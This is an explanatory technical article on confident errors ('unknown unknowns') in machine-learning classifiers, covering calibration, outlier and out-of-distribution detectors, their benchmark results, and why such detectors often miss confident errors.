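# Finding unknown unknowns in machine learning systems: outlier detection and its limits as a safety check

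## What unknown unknowns are and where they come from

In machine learning, an unknown unknown is an input that a model gets wrong with high confidence. Such errors matter most where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine, criminal justice or content moderation, because people there often review only the predictions the model is unsure about, and so miss the confident errors. A common additional safeguard is outlier detection, which scans a dataset or a stream of inputs for items that look unlike the rest. How much it helps depends on whether confident errors look unusual, and often they don't.

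Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier is trained on examples that people have labelled, and it assigns each new input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. A neural network classifier computes a raw score for each label, and a function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The label with the largest number becomes the prediction, and that number is the usual measure of confidence. Whoever runs the system picks a confidence threshold, τ. Predictions with confidence above τ go through automatically, and the rest can go to a human reviewer.

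### A definition and an example

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, give a compact definition. Write M(x) for the label that the model predicts for an input x, y(x) for the true label, and c(x) for the confidence. Then x is an unknown unknown if

M(x) ≠ y(x) and c(x) > τ.

A known unknown is an input that the model gets wrong, or may get wrong, while c(x) is at or below τ. The definition includes possible errors because low confidence is visible before anyone has checked the answer. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) gives the example of a system that sends a photograph to a person only when the model is unsure whether it shows a cat.

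Whether an error is a known unknown or an unknown unknown depends on the confidence threshold τ. An error at confidence 0.8 is an unknown unknown when τ is 0.65 and a known unknown when τ is 0.9. Experiments often use 0.65, which is not very demanding when there are only two labels, because the predicted label then always has a confidence of at least 0.5.

The definition also contains the true label, y(x), which the operator of a deployed system usually doesn't have. Researchers call the person or process that supplies it an oracle, and getting its answers takes time or money. Sometimes the operator learns the true label without asking, as when a customer complains to the bank about a fraudulent charge. *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, describes a firm that scans web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can avoid them. If the filter passes a hateful page as harmless,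 the firm may never find out. Finding such errors through random checks is slow. Suppose that one page in a thousand contains hate speech and that the classifier errs on 5% of each class. A reviewer then has to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the filter missed, and will also see about 1,000 harmless pages wrongly flagged as hateful.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives a simpler case. A model learns to tell cats from dogs using training photographs in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. Its features include nose shape, whiskers, eye shape and colour, but it can classify all of these photographs correctly by colour alone. A model that does so will label a white dog a cat, with high confidence, because every white animal in the training data was a cat.

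Lakkaraju and colleagues also created this case with 25,000 real photographs of cats and dogs. They trained models on black dogs and on cats of any other colour. When they searched for the models' confident errors, they repeatedly found white chihuahuas and brown dogs.

### Two senses of the term

Attenberg and colleagues took the phrase from Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, and used it in the narrow sense above, for cases where the model is confident and wrong. They complained that active learning, a family of methods for choosing which examples people should label next, mostly picks the examples the model is least certain about. That is a sensible way to improve a model near its decision boundary, but for anyone looking for confident errors, such methods "look exactly where we don't want to look".

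Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term more broadly, for any aspect of the world that a system's model leaves out. He argues that every model is incomplete. For example, nobody can list all the conditions for a car to start, which include fuel, a charged battery and no potato in the tailpipe. A model of everything would also be undesirable, because the error rate rises with a model's complexity relative to the size of its training set, so a complete model would need an enormous amount of data.

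His own research group ran into this problem when it trained a vision system to sort photographs of stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies into 54 groups, for use in monitoring the health of streams. Real stream samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species. The training method divides all possible images among the 54 groups, so the system always labels a twig as some insect. The team hoped that predictions for such objects would have low confidence, and tried rejecting every prediction whose confidence fell below a cut-off. At the cut-off where the two error rates were equal, the system rejected more than 20% of the familiar insects and accepted more than 20% of the novel objects.

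All those twigs are unknown unknowns in Dietterich's broad sense, but only the ones with confidence above the cut-off are in the narrow sense. Bansal and Weld connect the two senses by treating unmodelled aspects of the world as one cause of confident errors. The broad sense is still used, particularly in science. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) applies it to flaws in physical models that physicists may not know exist, and adds that a familiar approximation can become an unknown unknown if they misjudge its effect. From here on, the term has the narrow sense, because a person with true labels and a threshold can count confident errors, whereas nobody can count everything that a model leaves out.

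### Causes

The simplest cause is a group missing from the training data. Engineers use the word "slice" for a group of inputs that share a property and that they check for an unusually high error rate. "White dogs" is a slice with no training examples. Testing may not reveal the gap, because developers normally measure accuracy on examples they held back from training, and if those come from the same collection, they contain no white dogs either. Aroyo and Paritosh trace many weak spots to such gaps in the evaluation set.

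The missing group does harm because the model can use colour as a shortcut. Such a shortcut relies on a spurious correlation, in which a feature predicts the label in the data at hand but has no bearing on the task. A model that relied on noses and whiskers might classify a white dog correctly without having seen one in training. Colour would still be a shortcut if one training dog in a hundred were white, because it would give the right answer for 99% of the dogs, and using other features would improve training accuracy very little.

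Data can also shift after training. An out-of-distribution input is one drawn from a different distribution than the training data. Lakkaraju and colleagues produced such inputs by training models on Amazon reviews of electronics and testing them on reviews of books. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguishes several kinds of shift. The inputs may look different, as when a model trained on photographs of dogs receives drawings of dogs. The correct label for the same input may change, as it did for a cough once COVID-19 was spreading. The meaning of a label may also vary by place, as with regional words for a soft drink. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, single out inputs from new classes, because the model has no correct label for them, as when a cat-dog classifier receives an image of an aeroplane.

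Sometimes the inputs don't carry enough information. *Exploratory machine learning with unknown unknowns* concerns training sets in which one class is labelled as another because the recorded features are too poor to tell them apart. If the pet dataset recorded only colour, no algorithm could separate white dogs from white cats, and more examples of the same kind would not help. Such errors are also hard to find. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that the features can describe the different groups of errors, and acknowledge that otherwise no learning algorithm would do better than blind search.

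Finally, the model may be too simple for the task. Bansal and Weld illustrate confident errors with a classifier that separates two classes with one straight line, although pockets of the negative class lie far into the positive side. Such a classifier is typically more confident farther from the line, so its errors in the pockets have high confidence scores, unlike its errors near the line. Even complete and unbiased data would not fix this, because the classifier can only draw a straight line.

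### Unusual, uncertain and wrong

An outlier is a data point that differs from most points in a reference set, given a particular representation and distance measure. The representation is the list of numbers that stands for the input, such as its pixel values or a neural network's internal features. Whether a point is an outlier depends on all three choices, so they have to be stated. For example, if the reference set contains white cats and black dogs, a white dog resembles the cats in colour and the dogs in body shape. It is an outlier only when colour and shape are compared together.

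Outliers and out-of-distribution inputs overlap but are not the same. Li and colleagues point out that an outlier can be a rare draw from the training distribution. An input from a new distribution can also closely resemble the training data.

Neither property determines whether the model is right or whether its confidence is high. The table below gives an invented example of each combination, using the model that relies on colour. "Usual" means that the picture looks broadly like the training photographs, in that it is a photograph of a furry pet in a colour that occurs among them.

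| Input | Confidence | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | High | White cat, labelled cat | White dog, labelled cat (unknown unknown) |
| Usual | Low | Dark brown cat, labelled cat | Dark brown cat, labelled dog (known unknown) |
| Unusual | High | Cartoon of a white cat, labelled cat | White aeroplane, labelled cat (unknown unknown) |
| Unusual | Low | Cartoon of a grey cat, labelled cat | Cartoon of a grey dog, labelled cat (known unknown) |

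An outlier detector that relies on overall appearance would flag the bottom two rows. It would catch the aeroplane, raise a false alarm over the cartoon of the white cat, and miss the white dog.

Real models show the same mismatches. Li and colleagues examined networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Photographs containing objects from several classes got markedly lower confidence than the others, although they came from the training distribution. Images of striped textures came from outside that distribution, but their confidence scores looked just like those of ordinary ImageNet photographs. As Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) write in *Learning and the Unknown*, "uncertain is not unknown". In physics, an observation can be unusual without contradicting the theory. Gravitational-wave signals from merging black holes are rare, but Cruz-Martinez and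 colleagues note that they arrive at rates consistent with theory, so their rarity counts as a successful prediction.

### Errors that the confidence predicts

A model can make confident errors without being defective. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that 95% of all predictions with confidence 0.95 are correct. The other 5% are wrong, and each of these errors is an unknown unknown for any τ below 0.95. A calibrated system that makes a million such predictions a day will make about 50,000 confident errors in that time.

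Maurer and Bennette make this criticism of earlier work in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*. With τ at 0.65, even a perfectly calibrated model errs on 35% of the inputs right at the threshold, so finding those errors shows only that the confidence scores were accurate. They propose comparing the number of errors found with the number that the scores imply, which is the sum of 1 − c(x) over the inputs checked. If an oracle checks 100 predictions at confidence 0.95, the scores imply 5 errors. Finding 5 gives a ratio of 1, and finding 20 gives a ratio of 4, which indicates overconfidence. Expected errors harm the people affected just as much as unexpected ones, but an operator can plan for an error rate that is known in advance.

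In practice the rate is often higher than the scores imply, partly because of the training objective. As Valdenegro-Toro explains, the usual loss function compares the model's output with targets of exactly 0 or 1, which pushes the predicted probabilities towards 1 even when that certainty isn't justified. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, finds that modern networks remain significantly miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that large language models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. When *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 leading models, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

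Calibration also worsens when the data shift. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces a 2019 experiment by Ovadia and colleagues in which test inputs were corrupted in steps. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened with each step for several methods of estimating uncertainty. A model calibrated on last year's data may therefore be overconfident on this year's data.

A model can be well calibrated on current data and still fail systematically, because calibration is a property of a whole set of predictions. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions at confidence 0.95, and 50 of them are for white dogs. If it gets all 50 white dogs wrong and everything else right, its accuracy is 95%, so it passes the calibration test and the ratio of found to expected errors is 1. Among the white dogs alone, the expected number of errors is 2.5, so the ratio is 20.

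Confident errors often cluster. Lakkaraju and colleagues expect this wherever biased training data causes the errors, because the bias affects a whole kind of input. In a study by Attenberg and colleagues, the errors that people found formed coherent areas that a second model could learn to recognise. Clustered errors are more dangerous than scattered ones because they repeatedly affect the same people or kinds of case. They are also easier to find, since one misclassified white dog is a good reason to check other white dogs.

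## How outlier detectors score an input

An outlier detector gives each input x a single score, s(x), for how unusual it is, and flags the input if the score is above a threshold, λ. This threshold is separate from the confidence threshold τ. The detector's builder chooses λ, the rule for computing s(x), a reference set, and a representation. The reference set is usually the training data or a sample of it. The representation might be the columns of a table, a neural network's internal features, or an attribution map. Many papers reverse the sign, so that ordinary inputs get high scores, but in the formulas below, a higher score always means a more unusual input.

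Setting λ doesn't require any outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual practice of choosing λ so that the detector accepts a high fraction of ordinary data, such as 95%. With 1,000 ordinary inputs set aside, the operator sorts their scores from lowest to highest and puts λ just above the 950th. The other 50 are false alarms, and about 5% of ordinary inputs will also cause false alarms in use if the data don't shift.

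Researchers who work on images mostly call the task out-of-distribution detection, while those who work on tabular data call it outlier detection. Both groups use this approach and judge detectors by much the same measures.

### Measuring a detector

The most common measure of a detector's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary input, with ties counting as half. Suppose four ordinary inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and two outliers score 4 and 7. There are eight pairs of one outlier and one ordinary input. The outlier at 7 outscores all four ordinary inputs and the one at 4 outscores three of them, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Random scores give about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

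AUROC averages over all thresholds, but an operator has to pick one. The false positive rate at 95% recall, or FPR@95, is the fraction of outliers that the detector accepts when λ is set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs. For example, with 100 ordinary inputs and 20 outliers, if 8 of the outliers score below the λ that accepts 95 of the ordinary inputs, the FPR@95 is 8/20, or 40%. "Positive" here means "judged ordinary", so a false positive is a missed outlier. Lower is better, and random scores give 95%.

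### Global and local outliers

The k-nearest-neighbour score, or kNN, is the distance from an input to the k-th closest point in the reference set:

s(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍k₎‖

Here z(x) is the input's representation and z₍k₎ is that of its k-th closest reference point. Using the k-th neighbour rather than the closest prevents a single stray reference point nearby from making an odd input look ordinary.

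This score works well for global outliers, which are far from all the data, but it can miss local outliers, which are unusual only compared with the points near them. Suppose a company card has payments of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 euros for lunches, payments of 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300 euros for business trips, and one payment of 40 euros for a lunch. A payment of 50,000 euros would be a global outlier. The 40-euro payment is a local outlier because it is very large for a lunch. With k = 2, its kNN score is 32, because the second-closest payment is the 8-euro one. Every business trip scores 100 or 200, so the detector ranks them all as more unusual than the 40-euro lunch.

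The local outlier factor, or LOF, which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, corrects for this. As Fu and Fan (2025), in *UNIOD*, put it in words, LOF compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. The calculation has two steps:

density(x) = 1 / average of max(d(x, n), r(n)), over the k nearest neighbours n of x

LOF(x) = average density of the k nearest neighbours of x / density(x)

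Here d(x, n) is the distance between x and n, and r(n) is the distance from n to its own k-th neighbour. The maximum keeps the density from rising sharply when two points lie very close together. A LOF near 1 means that a point is about as crowded as its neighbours. For the 40-euro payment, the two distances are 31 and 32, so its density is 1/31.5. Its neighbours, at 8 and 9 euros, each have a density of 1/1.5. The LOF is therefore 31.5/1.5 = 21. All four business trips have a LOF of exactly 1, and the lunches range from 0.67 to 1.25.

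Isolation forest, introduced by Fei Tony Liu and colleagues in 2008, does without distances. It builds many random trees, each of which repeatedly picks a feature at random and cuts the data at a random value. A point far from the others tends to end up alone after a few cuts, while a point in a crowd takes many. The score is

s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c(n))

where h(x) is the average number of cuts needed to isolate x, and c(n) is the average expected for a tree built on n points. For n = 256, c(n) is about 10.2. An input that takes 4 cuts on average scores 0.76, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44.

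Vu, Liu and Zhou (2025) compared the global and local approaches in *A Trainable Centrality Framework for Modern Data*. Their system, FUSE, is a neural network with two outputs. The global output learns from comparisons of two points' distances to a randomly chosen third, so it ranks points by their position in the dataset as a whole. The local output approximates the density around each point. On Ionosphere, a dataset of 351 points whose outliers are mostly local, the global output reached an AUROC of 0.870 and the local output 0.959. LOF scored 0.903 and isolation forest 0.853.

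On Breastw, a medical dataset whose outliers are mostly global, isolation forest reached 0.987 and LOF 0.497, which is no better than chance. The local version of FUSE reached 0.987 and the global version 0.988, so a local score can detect global outliers well, even though LOF didn't. Both datasets are small, and Vu and colleagues tuned every method by cross-validation, which an operator without labelled outliers couldn't do in the same way.

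Jindal (2023), in *Neighborhood Density Estimation Using Space-Partitioning Based Hashing Schemes*, found a similar split with FiRE, a fast detector designed to pick out rare cells in biological samples. In simulated data, FiRE caught the global outliers but missed points that differed only slightly from their own cluster. It found those too when Jindal used much finer codes to group similar points. In a real sample of about 68,000 blood cells, FiRE gave its highest scores to the rarest type, which made up 0.3% of the cells. There was nothing wrong with these cells, and a biologist would want to find them.

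### Scores from a neural network

Distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of whether two photographs show similar things, so image outlier detectors usually use a representation from the classifier. A common choice is the output of the network's penultimate layer, a list of numbers from which the network computes the raw score for each label. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, this list has 2,048 entries.

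Sun and colleagues applied the kNN score to these features after rescaling every feature vector to length 1. Ordinary images tend to have longer feature vectors than outliers, so without rescaling, the distances between ordinary images can be large. Rescaling cut the FPR@95 by 61 percentage points in their ImageNet experiment.

The Mahalanobis score replaces the stored reference points with a summary of each class. Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed it as a detector for neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Write f(x) for the network's features, μ_c for the average features of class c, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. Then

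s(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the closest class average, scaled by how much the data normally varies in each direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25. A point 2 units from the average along the first feature scores 2²/4 = 1, while a point 2 units away along the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16.

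The formula treats each class as a single bell-shaped cloud. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on real features and found that the classes did not have this shape. In their experiment on an ordinary ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis score had an average FPR@95 of 87%, against 55% for kNN. The formula also uses the inverse of Σ, but *Igeood* (2022) notes that this inverse often doesn't exist, so programs have to use a substitute called the pseudo-inverse.

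The cheapest scores use only the classifier's output. The standard baseline since 2017 has been maximum softmax probability, or MSP, which is simply the confidence c(x) from the previous section. As an outlier score it becomes

s(x) = 1 − c(x)

This detector flags inputs on which the model has low confidence, so it can't flag an unknown unknown without also flagging every prediction with lower confidence.

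Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a different function of the same outputs. The raw scores that a classifier computes for its labels are known as logits. If the logits for input x are f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, the energy is

E(x) = −T · log(e^(f₁(x)/T) + e^(f₂(x)/T) + …)

where T is a constant, usually 1. Higher energy means a more unusual input. The difference from confidence is easiest to see with two labels. Logits of 12 and 4 give a confidence of 0.9997, and so do logits of 6 and −2, because softmax depends only on the gap between them. The energies are about −12 and −6. Energy keeps the overall size of the logits, which tends to be larger for familiar inputs, whereas softmax discards it.

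Liu and colleagues compare two images scored by a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network gave a confidence of 1.0 to an ordinary test image and 0.99 to an outlier, a photograph of a house number. The images' energies, −11.19 and −7.11, are much easier to tell apart. Over six sets of outliers, replacing MSP with energy lowered the average FPR@95 from 51% to 33%.

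They also retrained the network to give low energy to its training images and high energy to a large collection of unrelated images from the web. That brought the average down to 3.3%. Unlike the basic score, this method needs examples of outliers to train on, though they don't need class labels.

Energy also has a weakness, because some classes get larger logits whatever the input. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting each class's average logit before computing the energy. Energy isn't always the best logit-based score, either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared three simple scores on several networks. MSP did best on ResNet-50d, energy on MobileNetV3, and the largest logit alone on Swin Transformer.

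### Requirements and running cost

The table shows what each score needs. All of them also need some ordinary inputs for setting λ.

| Score | Needed beforehand | Work for each input | Examples of outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN distance | Stored reference points | Find the nearest neighbours | None |
| LOF | Stored reference points and their densities | Find the neighbours and compare densities | None |
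| Isolation forest | Random trees built on a reference sample | Follow the input through each tree | None |
| Mahalanobis | Labelled training data, access to network features | Compare features with each class average | None in the basic form |
| MSP | A trained classifier | Read off the highest probability | None |
| Energy | A trained classifier, access to its logits | Add up exponentials of the logits | Only for retraining |

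The original Mahalanobis detector combined scores from several layers of the network, and *Igeood* explains that the weights for combining them came from a small model trained on a mixture of ordinary inputs and outliers. Its published results therefore depend on outlier examples slightly more than the formula suggests. Limited access to a classifier can also rule out some detectors. A company that rents a classifier and receives only the predicted labels can't compute MSP or energy, although it can still run kNN on features from another network.

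Scoring is fast because the classifier's normal pass through the network already produces the features and logits, and most scores then need only a little arithmetic or a lookup. In Sun and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, MSP and energy took 7.04 milliseconds per image including the pass through the network, kNN took 10.31 and Mahalanobis took 35.83. When they kept only a random 1% of the reference images, kNN also took 7.04 milliseconds, and its FPR@95 hardly changed (54.3% against 54.7%). The smaller set also saves memory, since the features of all 1.28 million training images take up about 10 gigabytes.

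One machine can score a million images in about two hours at 7 milliseconds each, while a person labeling them at ten seconds each would need about 2,800 hours. This difference in speed is the main attraction of outlier detection as a safety check.

Somebody has to look at each alarm. In a stream with a million ordinary inputs and 1,000 outliers, a detector with an FPR@95 of 20% would catch 800 of the outliers and raise 50,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be for real outliers. The model will also have classified some of those outliers correctly. Raising λ reduces the number of alarms, but the detector then misses more outliers.

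### Current results on images

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. The eight sets of test outliers ranged from images closely related to ImageNet's classes to handwritten digits. No detector was best in every test. SCALE, which adjusts the network's internal activations before computing an energy score, did best on average, but its mean rank was only 5.15 out of 21.

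The particular pairing of detector and network explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. SCALE and several other detectors did best or nearly best on the network trained with the standard recipe, probably because their designers had developed them on it. Published results may therefore not carry over to a network trained with a different recipe. A more accurate classifier doesn't guarantee better outlier detection, since average AUROC fell slightly as accuracy rose above the standard network's 76%.

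The choice of test outliers mattered even more, explaining 34% of the variation. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, show how much difference this choice can make. They searched ImageNet's validation set for mistakenly included images that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One image shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, but is labelled "electric ray". Several annotators checked the candidates, and 655 images remained.

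The next table covers some of the test sets in their comparison. For each set, it gives the lowest FPR@95 that any of 21 detectors achieved with the network EVA02-L.

| Test outliers | Best detector | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | ViM | 1.2% |
| NINCO | Mahalanobis++ | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | NECO | 18.8% |
| Places | NNGuide | 25.3% |
| IN1k-OOD | NAC | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Mahalanobis++ | 65.0% |

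Five different detectors come first on these six sets. Mahalanobis++, a 2025 version of the Mahalanobis score, rescales the features to length 1, the same step that helped kNN so much. Taking the best figure for each set somewhat overstates how well an operator would do, because an operator has to choose a detector in advance, without knowing which images are outliers. But the Places and IN1k-OOD sets contain some images that do belong to ImageNet classes, which makes detectors look worse than they are.

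Across all eight classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried, the lowest FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k was 64.4%, so even the best combination accepted nearly two thirds of the outliers. A reader who looked only at AUROC would have missed part of the problem. For EVA02-L, the best AUROC was about the same on Fi-ImageNet-1k (84.2%) as on IN1k-OOD (83.3%), but the best FPR@95 was 17 points worse on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

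These images are unusually hard because people had already mistaken them for members of ImageNet classes. An ordinary stream of inputs would contain many easier outliers. But the images are a fair test of whether a detector can catch an unfamiliar object that closely resembles a familiar one.

Models that match images with text did somewhat better. Rozumnyi and colleagues gave them the 1,000 class names plus a long list, written by a language model, of similar things outside those classes, and flagged images that matched the extra names. The best FPR@95 was about 51%. When the list instead contained the true names of the outliers, the best model's rate dropped to 6%. So the model's features could already separate most of these images, but it had lacked the right list of names. An operator worried about unforeseen inputs doesn't have that list either.

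Another option is to combine detectors. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that an ensemble of several scores beat existing single methods on CIFAR and ImageNet, for outliers both near to and far from the training classes. Retraining may be worth the effort for a specialised task. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, compared six methods on photographs of plant diseases and found that retraining with an energy objective worked best and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Some of the more complicated training methods became unstable on this dataset, a problem earlier papers had hardly mentioned.

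Krumpl and colleagues also measured how well the scores separated wrong predictions from right ones on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which is a separate task from detecting outliers. The AUROC was 63% for kNN and 85% for MSP. MSP scores higher because it ranks predictions from least to most confident, but this also puts confident errors last.

### Current results on tables

For tabular data, the usual benchmark since 2022 has been ADBench, a collection of 57 datasets on which plain kNN does about as well as much newer methods. *MACRODATA* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) explains that the leading newer methods treat outliers as points with a lot of random noise added to every feature, and that kNN also measures distance across all features at once. Their shared success suggests that ADBench consists mostly of global outliers.

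Ding and colleagues then built a much larger benchmark of 2,446 datasets covering fraud, equipment faults and several kinds of artificial outlier. They ran 14 methods on it. The table shows the average rank of six of them, where 1 would mean first place on every dataset.

| Method | Type | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | Pretrained network | 4.84 |
| EGMM | Ensemble of density models | 4.88 |
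| TabPFN-OD | Pretrained network | 5.22 |
| LOF | Local density | 6.20 |
| kNN | Distance | 6.68 |
| Isolation forest | Random cuts | 9.56 |

LOF does better than kNN here, as expected when the data contain more local outliers. OutFormer is a network pretrained on many other datasets to detect outliers, so it can score a new table without fitting or tuning. It was also among the fastest methods, while EGMM was slow. Ding and colleagues recommend such networks as the default, which seems reasonable, but OutFormer's average rank was near 5 out of 14, so other methods often beat it.

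Not having to tune a detector is an advantage. The older methods depend on settings such as k, and Fu and Fan show that the best settings vary considerably between datasets. Without labelled outliers, an operator has no direct way to find the best settings. Fu and Fan's detector, UniOD, avoids this problem by learning from labelled outliers in other datasets.

Ding and colleagues kept only datasets in which a classifier trained on labelled outliers could tell outliers from ordinary points at least moderately well, so even the hard datasets contain some usable signal. They also found that methods trained on such labels did significantly better than all the unsupervised ones. Outlier detection is faster and less expensive without labels, but it is also less accurate.

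## Why outlier detectors miss confident errors

In the earlier example of black dogs and white or brown cats, a white dog is unusual only in its combination of colour and shape. Suppose we describe each animal by its colour, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and its shape, 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. A black dog is at (0, 1), a white cat at (1, 0) and a white dog at (1, 1). The white dog is one unit away from the closest training animal, while each white cat has many others close to it, so a kNN score on these two numbers would flag the white dog.

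Image detectors usually take their features from the classifier, though, so this classifier's reliance on colour, which causes the error, can also hide it from the detector. If the features shrink shape to a twentieth of its size, the white dog moves to (1, 0.05), which may be closer to the white cats than they are to each other. If the features drop shape altogether, a white dog and an equally white cat have identical features, so every score computed from those features is the same for both. This includes MSP and energy, because the network computes its logits from the same features. The Mahalanobis score can magnify a small difference, but it can't recover information that the network has discarded.

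The reference set also matters. Suppose the operator uses a representation that keeps both colour and shape, but compares each new photograph with last month's inputs instead of the training data. If 3% of those inputs were white dogs, a new white dog has plenty of close neighbours and gets an ordinary outlier score, even though the classifier still labels it a cat.

### A worked count

A hypothetical stream of 10,000 photographs contains 100 far outliers, such as cartoons and aeroplanes, and the model gets 40 of them wrong. Another 300 are white dogs, which the model labels as cats. It gets the other 9,600 right, and all 340 errors have confidence above τ. The detector flags 90 of the far outliers and 110 of the other 9,900 photographs. It picks those 110 more or less at random because white dogs look ordinary in its features. The table gives the expected numbers.

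| Group | Inputs | Errors | Alarms | Errors among the alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far outliers | 100 | 40 | 90 | 36 |
| White dogs | 300 | 300 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Other pets | 9,600 | 0 | 106.7 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 340 | 200 | 39.3 |

This detector finds 90% of the outliers with a false alarm rate of 1.1%, which is excellent by the usual measures, but it flags only about 39 of the 340 errors, or 12%. Checking the alarms is still worth a reviewer's time, because 200 randomly chosen inputs would contain only about 7 errors rather than 39. The inputs without an alarm have an error rate of 3.1%, barely below the 3.4% for the stream as a whole.

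Improving the detector would barely help. A perfect one, which flagged only the 100 far outliers, would find 40 errors instead of 39.

### The case against using the classifier's own features

Li and colleagues argue more generally that detectors built on a trained classifier don't measure the probability that an input came from a different distribution. Feature-based scores measure distance from the training data, and logit-based scores measure doubt about which label to assign. The argument is mainly about inputs from new classes. It assumes that the classifier was trained only on the ordinary classes, so training did not require it to learn what separates those classes from everything else.

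In one experiment, a small network was trained on three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and reached 95% accuracy on them. When it was shown dogs, their features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network had only needed to learn features that distinguish cats from vehicles, and most of those also distinguish dogs from vehicles.

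A larger model trained on more varied data learns more features, so Li and colleagues also estimated how well any feature-based detector could do. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both ordinary images and outliers, which gave it information that a real detector never has. With ImageNet as the ordinary data and the ImageNet-OOD test set as the outliers, over 5% error remained even for the largest version of DINOv2, a network pretrained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, which is a bit strong, because a nonlinear classifier or one with access to earlier layers might do better. Still, the detectors they tested did worse than the linear classifier.

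Much of that gap came from features that were irrelevant to the outliers. When Li and colleagues used the outliers to choose how many principal components (the directions in which the features vary most) to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on plants and animals from iNaturalist. An operator who doesn't know what the outliers will be can't make this choice.

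The logit-based scores also did badly, with an average FPR@95 above 60% over 14 ImageNet models. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it was above 95% when the outliers came from SNLI, a different collection of sentence pairs. The SNLI result is less alarming than it looks, because SNLI has the same three labels as the training data. The model can therefore be right about SNLI pairs, and a detector that flagged them all could reject many correct answers.

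One might hope to avoid the classifier by modelling the ordinary data directly and flagging whatever has low probability. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional counterexample. Ordinary inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and outliers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary data gives −2 and 2 the same score, since they are equally far from 0. By Bayes' rule, what matters is the ratio of the two densities:

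p(x | outlier) / p(x | ordinary) = e^(2x − 2)

This is about 7.4 at x = 2 and 0.0025 at x = −2. The perfect density model has an AUROC of about 0.86, whereas using x as the score gives 0.92. The simple score does better because it uses the direction of the outliers, which cannot be learned from ordinary data.

Li and colleagues tested several common remedies as well:

- Training a network to be uncertain on a collection of outliers improved detection of most new classes. It also cut accuracy by over 10 percentage points on familiar classes in altered images.
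- An extra "none of these" class worked when the test outliers resembled the training outliers. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its outliers, could detect bottles and cans but not hamsters.
- Bayesian methods and ensembles flag inputs on which several plausible models disagree. With more ordinary training data the models converge, so the disagreement fades even though foreign inputs still exist.

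### What the theory rules out

These experiments leave open whether a better algorithm could succeed. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, examines what any algorithm could learn from ordinary data alone. It considers pairs of distributions, one for ordinary data and one for outliers. Detection is learnable over a set of such pairs if a single algorithm, as its training data grows, comes arbitrarily close to the best available detector for every pair.

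"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" (Fang et al., 2022) proves that detection is not learnable over all possible pairs of ordinary and outlier distributions, as long as the algorithm has at least two different detectors to choose from. The difficulty arises when an ordinary input and an outlier can look exactly the same. The best decision then depends on which is more common, and the training data contain no information about the outliers.

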